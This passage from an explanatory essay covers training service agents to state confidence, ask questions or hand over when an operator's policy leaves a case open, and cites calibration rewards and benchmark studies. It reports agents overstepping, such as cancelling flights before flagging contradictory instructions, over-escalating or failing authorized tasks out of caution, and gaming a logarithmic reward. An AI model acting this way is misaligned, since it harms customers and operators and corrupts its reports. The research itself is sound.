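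Adding clauses to the policy can also create new gaps. Suppose the airline writes its permissive clause more broadly: "After an upgrade, a reservation follows the rules for its new cabin." This settles the upgrade trick. But the airline's policy also lets customers cancel any business flight, so a basic economy customer could upgrade to business and cancel the whole trip. The narrower clause covers only flight changes, so the airline would have to decide separately whether to allow this.

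## Training the agent to express uncertainty or hand over

Even a revised policy leaves some cases open. In these cases, an agent should have a better option than guessing and sounding certain. Developers can train it to express doubt, but only if the training data indicates which cases are doubtful.

### Four ways to act on doubt

An agent that doesn't know whether the airline allows the upgrade trick can respond in four ways.

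| Behavior | What the agent might write | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| State a confidence | "Probability that the airline would refuse: 60%." | The operator's software, which can compare the number with a threshold |
| Say that the policy is unclear | "Our rules don't say whether you can change an upgraded ticket." | The customer, who learns that there is something to dispute |
| Ask a question | "Would you still want the upgrade if you couldn't change the flight?" | The agent, if the customer has the missing information |
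| Hand over | "I'm passing this to a supervisor who can decide." | A person with the authority to decide |

An agent that admits the policy is unclear must still grant the request, refuse it or hand it over. Asking a question helps when the request itself is incomplete. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an agent to give Sarah a bonus without saying which Sarah or how much. The paper recommends a targeted question for missing details, one limited check for an unconfirmed fact, and a request for approval before a binding action. If the obstacle remains, the agent should hand the request to a human and report what it tried, what it couldn't establish and what the human needs to decide.

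Their categories don't include gaps in the operator's policy, but the same reasoning suggests that the agent should hand over in these cases, because neither the customer nor the database can supply the airline's rule.

A hand-over helps only if the person who receives it knows more than the agent or has the authority to decide. Service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, follow standard procedures laid out as decision trees (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). A worker who has only the airline's written rules would also have to guess about the upgrade trick, so the case should go to someone who can speak for the airline.

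That person doesn't always need to take over the conversation. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a message in which an agent asks a colleague a question with fixed options, and a default applies if no answer arrives in time. The agent then finishes the task itself. For the upgrade trick, the agent could ask a supervisor who may know the answer, which would take the supervisor less time than a full transfer.

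Graders also need to distinguish these behaviors. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into programs made of yes-or-no checks, counts a reply as an escalation if it transfers the customer to a human, opens a ticket for a human or promises that a human will contact them. Refusing, asking a clarifying question or giving a support phone number doesn't count. A separate check determines whether escalation was warranted, and the agent fails if it escalates needlessly or doesn't escalate when it should.

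### Why guessing pays

Suppose an agent believes that the gold action is "refuse" with probability $q$ and "allow" with probability $1-q$. If a match earns 1 and a miss earns 0, refusing earns $q$ on average and allowing earns $1-q$. A hand-over with reward $h$ is the best choice only when

$$h > \max(q,\ 1-q).$$

The right side is never below 0.5, because even an agent with no idea what the labeler wanted earns 0.5 on average by guessing. A hand-over worth nothing is therefore never the best choice. With $h = 0.7$, handing over is the best choice whenever $q$ is between 0.3 and 0.7.

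The database check in τ-bench gives a hand-over the same score as a refusal, which is $q$ on average. An agent that leans toward "refuse" therefore gains nothing by handing over, and one that leans toward "allow" scores higher by changing the flight.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that when a test gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, "I don't know" is never a model's best response, whatever it believes about the correct answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine graded this way, and the other gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

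They propose scoring a correct answer 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer $-\frac{t}{1-t}$, where $t$ is a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. For an agent whose chance of being right is $p$, acting earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) An agent that is 60% confident that the airline wants a refusal would expect

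$$0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$$

from refusing, so it should hand over for a score of 0. At 80% confidence it would expect $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$, so it should refuse.

Giving the agent a reward of $t$ for a hand-over, 1 for a match and 0 for a miss creates the same incentive without negative scores. The two schemes differ only by a constant and a change of scale, so the $h$ in the earlier inequality is the confidence the developer requires before the agent acts alone.

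Kalai and colleagues designed the rule for evaluations, but a developer could also use it as a training reward. Stating $t$ in the prompt would suit a model that serves many operators, because an airline could then require more confidence than a hotel.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

The threshold rule rewards a good decision about when to act, but it doesn't require the agent to report how sure it is. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is correct in 70% of the cases to which it assigns 70%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to state a confidence $c$ with each answer, using the reward

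$$R = a - (c-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer matches the gold answer and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. If the answer has probability $p$ of matching, the average reward works out to

$$p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance of matching, $c = p$. It then equals $p^2$, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to match. A model with a 60% chance of matching earns 0.36 on average if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it claims to be certain.

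Some rules that reward calibration would not work here. Damani and colleagues show that under a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, an agent can increase its reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with GRPO on 20,000 questions, each with several paragraphs of text. In two-thirds of the examples, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The table shows the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

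| Training | Accuracy on similar questions | Confidence gap, similar questions | Confidence gap, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for matching only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for matching and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated the gap on familiar questions with little loss of accuracy. On other datasets, the usual reward made calibration worse than before training, while the calibration reward roughly halved the original gap. The remaining gap of 21 percentage points is still large, and it is the more relevant figure for an agent facing an unseen policy. On unfamiliar data, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers also tended to add up to more than 100%. An agent with this fault could be confident both that the airline would refuse the upgrade trick and that it would allow it.

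### Why one annotator can't teach doubt

Every question in that experiment had a correct answer, so a model's chance of matching the gold answer was also its chance of being right. In a gray-zone case, $p$ is only the agent's chance of agreeing with the annotator. If one annotator labels every case where a customer proposes the upgrade trick "refuse", the agent gets the most reward by refusing with 100% confidence. It would be perfectly calibrated to the annotator's labels, even if four in ten competent readers would have allowed the change.

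The threshold rule has the same weakness, because an agent that is certain to match will act at any threshold below 100%. These conclusions follow from the formulas, and no published experiment appears to have tested them on policy agents. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover errors that depend on context missing from the prompt. In their example, a user asks a question about phones, meaning land lines, and the model answers about cellphones. An operator's unwritten wishes are missing from the prompt in the same way.

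An inconsistent annotator could do less harm to calibration than a consistent one. If five of the ten upgrade customers are labeled "refuse" and five "allow", an agent that can't tell them apart has a 50% chance of matching each label and should report 50% confidence. With $t = 0.75$, it would hand over all ten. But a developer can't count on this, because the agent may still use some incidental detail to tell the cases apart.

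Collecting the disagreement deliberately is safer. Six of the earlier ten readers would refuse the upgrade trick, but a majority vote would again produce a single certain label. The developer could instead draw one reader's answer at random each time the case comes up in training, so that "refuse" matches 60% of the time. Or the developer could compare the agent's stated confidence $c$ in "refuse" with the share of readers who chose it, using a reward of $-(c-0.6)^2$. The readers must judge independently, because ten annotators whose manager has told them to refuse workarounds provide no more evidence of doubt than one.

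The alternative is to have someone who has reviewed the policy explicitly mark the case "undecided", then reward the agent for handing it over or admitting that the policy leaves it open. This doesn't require estimating how many readers would refuse, and it can record doubt even if only one careful reviewer has found it.

The choice between the two also depends on what models can learn. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, studied contexts with $k$ equally likely next tokens. In their mathematical model, storing such a distribution takes about $k$ times as much capacity as storing a single answer. Learning from one sampled token at a time also leaves a lasting error proportional to

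$$\frac{k-1}{k},$$

which is zero for a single answer and already half its maximum when there are two.

They then trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on artificial text whose word probabilities they knew. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the models predicted worse where more words were plausible, and they gave too much probability to words that should never have followed. Zucchet and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, though they had to estimate the true probabilities from a larger model's predictions.

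A choice between refusing and allowing is at the mild end of this range, so an agent should still be able to learn a 60–40 split. The difficulty could matter more for product returns, where the annotators in DRIP-R found several plausible outcomes per task. Training small models on the full distribution instead of sampled words reduced the error, especially where many words were plausible. By analogy, scoring an agent against the recorded share of readers who gave each answer should work better than drawing one reader's answer at a time. An "undecided" mark may be easier still to learn, because it is a single response.

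### How well agents learn to abstain and ask

Current agents have plenty of room to improve. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one version of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. In the other, a single change to the request, the environment or the tools makes it wrong to act, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

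Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models tested, all available by May 2026, handling 59.5% of pairs correctly. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks on which they should act and 59.1% of those on which they should abstain. The gap was widest when the request contained conflicting constraints, with averages of 90% and 41%. In one such task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

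Agents apparently can notice a reason to stop and still continue. When the reason appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at stopping, so developers can't assume that more capable agents will be better at it.

These results show that agents often act when they should stop, which is a different problem from refusing too firmly. AgentAbstain counts both refusals and clarifying questions as abstaining, so it doesn't measure whether an agent hands over when it should. Its tasks don't include gaps in an operator's policy.

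*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the airline's situation because a human holds the missing information. The benchmark adds three to five gaps to each of 300 coding and database tasks, such as a request to count "quick" pit stops with no definition of quick. The agent can question a simulated human, who answers only if the question targets one of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the information in advance, but only 39.3% when it had to discover the gaps and ask about them. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 86.0% to 17.3%.

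Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Ignoring that final reward, a question pays when its chance $p$ of targeting a gap satisfies

$$0.3p - 0.1(1-p) > 0,$$

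or $p > 25\%$. An operator with busy supervisors could raise the penalty to 0.9, so that a question would pay only above 75%.

After training on 120 tasks, the model asked more relevant questions, found more gaps and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. That is encouraging for unseen policies, but they tested it on only 30 new tasks in each field. They also required every gap to have one clear answer that the human already knew. A supervisor may have no such answer about the upgrade trick until the airline decides.

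The best evidence for explicitly marking cases "undecided" comes from training models to ask users clarifying questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used datasets that label each query as ambiguous or clear. One ambiguous query asks for a company's loss carryforward without specifying the year, although the accompanying table covers two years. They rewarded correct answers and informative questions, and added a bonus that depended on the query's label.

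| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Query labeled ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Query labeled clear | −0.3 | 0 |

In Li and colleagues' main test, a set of financial queries, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation never asked a question. After reinforcement learning, it asked questions about 87% of the ambiguous queries and 26% of the clear ones. When they removed the bonus, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous queries, so it had evidently learned when to ask largely from the label. Prompting a similar model to decide for itself when to ask had worked badly, since it asked more often about clear queries than ambiguous ones.

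A developer could use the same bonus for hand-overs, replacing "ambiguous" with "undecided". The evidence for this is indirect, because the users in this experiment knew what they meant, while an airline customer can't fill a gap in the airline's policy.

Training can also teach a model to weigh the cost of a hand-over. If a hand-over costs $c_\ell$ in staff time and a wrong decision costs $c_w$, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that a calibrated agent should hand over when its confidence is below

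$$1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}.$$

They trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of this comparison involving hotel bookings, loans and online comments. It then made the right choice almost every time, even on film recommendations, which weren't in its training data. But the prompt included how accurate the model's prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its accuracy fell to about 84%. It had learned to make the comparison but not to judge how sure it should be. An agent following an airline's policy isn't told that six of ten readers would refuse the upgrade trick, so it would still have to learn to estimate this itself, which is harder.

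### When handing over becomes a habit

Labels that reward hand-overs can also teach a spurious rule. If every "undecided" case involves a basic economy ticket, the agent could learn to hand over whenever a customer mentions basic economy. Training on permitted upgrades and forbidden flight changes for these tickets would discourage this rule, because the gold action in those cases isn't a hand-over. A stronger remedy is to add a third version of the policy to the training on permissive and restrictive clauses. This version would have neither clause, and the gold action would be to hand over.

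An agent that ignores the policy and always hands over would be right only a third of the time. This fixes a rule about basic economy, but the agent could still learn to hand over every request the policy doesn't mention, such as a hotel guest's request for a second pillow. Handing over that request would do less damage than refusing it, since the guest would probably still get the pillow, but it would waste the guest's and the staff's time.

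Some models already hand over too readily. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each of eight models was equally likely to act or escalate. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini but 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, so the same training labels could improve one model's threshold and worsen the other's.

Instructing an agent to be careful can also make it fail tasks the user has authorized. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian told agents to pause before risky actions, then tested them on 24 tasks that the user had clearly authorized. GPT-4o's successes fell from 19 to 1 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 7 to 2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 11 to 15. A program that intercepted tool calls and checked for missing details, unconfirmed facts and user approval worked better, with 22 successes for GPT-4o. It also blocked 90% of the hazardous actions. An airline could use such a program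 to hold any flight change that follows an upgrade until a supervisor approves it, but someone would have to notice the gap first.

Unnecessary hand-overs are the main reason to worry about staff time. Suppose an airline's agent handed over 87% of gray-zone cases and 26% of the others, the rates at which the trained model asked questions about ambiguous and clear queries. If ten of 100 conversations were gray-zone cases, the agent would hand over about 32, 23 of them unnecessarily. The average service chat in the Alibaba study lasted nearly eight minutes. At that length, the unnecessary hand-overs would take about three hours.

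Whether a hand-over is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. Take the earlier example in which wrongly changing a flight costs the airline \$200 and wrongly refusing costs \$50, and suppose a supervisor's time costs \$10. If $g$ is the probability that the airline would approve the change, the expected costs are

$$\text{refuse: } 50g, \qquad \text{grant: } 200(1-g), \qquad \text{hand over: } 10.$$

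Handing over is cheapest when $g$ is between 20% and 95%. For the hotel pillow, wrongly granting the request costs at most \$2, so a \$10 hand-over is never worthwhile. An agent that weighs these costs wouldn't hand pillow requests over to the hotel's staff, even though the policy doesn't mention pillows.

The cost also falls if the operator learns from the cases it receives. In the CHAP protocol, the agent gives a reason for each abstention, such as a conflict in the policy, and frequent abstentions can alert the operator to unclear rules. If 100 customers try the upgrade trick each month, handing over every case costs the airline \$1,000. If a supervisor decides the question once and the airline adds the answer to its policy, the agent no longer needs to hand over these cases.

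Human help is also more effective in some situations than in others. In August 2024, Wang and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 647 Alibaba service workers, about half of whom supervised an AI agent on standardized chats. Workers preserved service quality when they took over because a problem was beyond the agent's ability. They were less successful when an algorithm escalated the chat because the customer was already frustrated. In those chats they also put in less effort, sending fewer messages and seeking less information. The workers weren't resolving policy gaps, but the result suggests that an agent should hand over when it discovers a gap, before the customer becomes frustrated.

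A more awkward objection is that handing over may break the policy. The airline policy in τ-bench allows a transfer only when the agent can't handle the request within the scope of its actions. The agent has tools for upgrading a ticket and changing a flight, so on a literal reading it should decide the case itself. Inventing a rule for the airline is arguably outside the agent's scope, but then the transfer rule is ambiguous too. In task 13 of the original benchmark, a customer wanted a way around a forbidden change, and the gold action was to hand over. This suggests that the benchmark's builders didn't apply the literal reading everywhere.

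Graders may punish a justified hand-over too. *MM-tau-p²* (2026) describes telecom customers whose phones had locked SIM cards that the agent could not unlock. Transferring these customers was correct, but language-model judges sometimes marked the conversation as a failure only because the agent had transferred the customer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both gave contradictory verdicts on similar conversations. A developer who used such verdicts as rewards would be labeling the hand-over itself arbitrarily.

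An operator can remove the conflict by adding a default clause, such as "If these rules do not settle a request, transfer the customer to a supervisor," which makes a hand-over the gold action. The clause should be short, because agents have trouble with nested conditions. When Liu, Wang and colleagues increased the depth of a policy's if-then rules from one level to three, Qwen-3-32B's success rate on their hardest set of tasks fell from 71% to 11%.

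Other operators will have no supervisor on duty at night, or won't want transfers at all. A developer who trains one agent for all of them should therefore vary the transfer rule across training policies, so that the agent learns to check whether it may hand over. If it may not, it can still tell the customer that the rules don't cover the request, then make the decision with the least expected harm.
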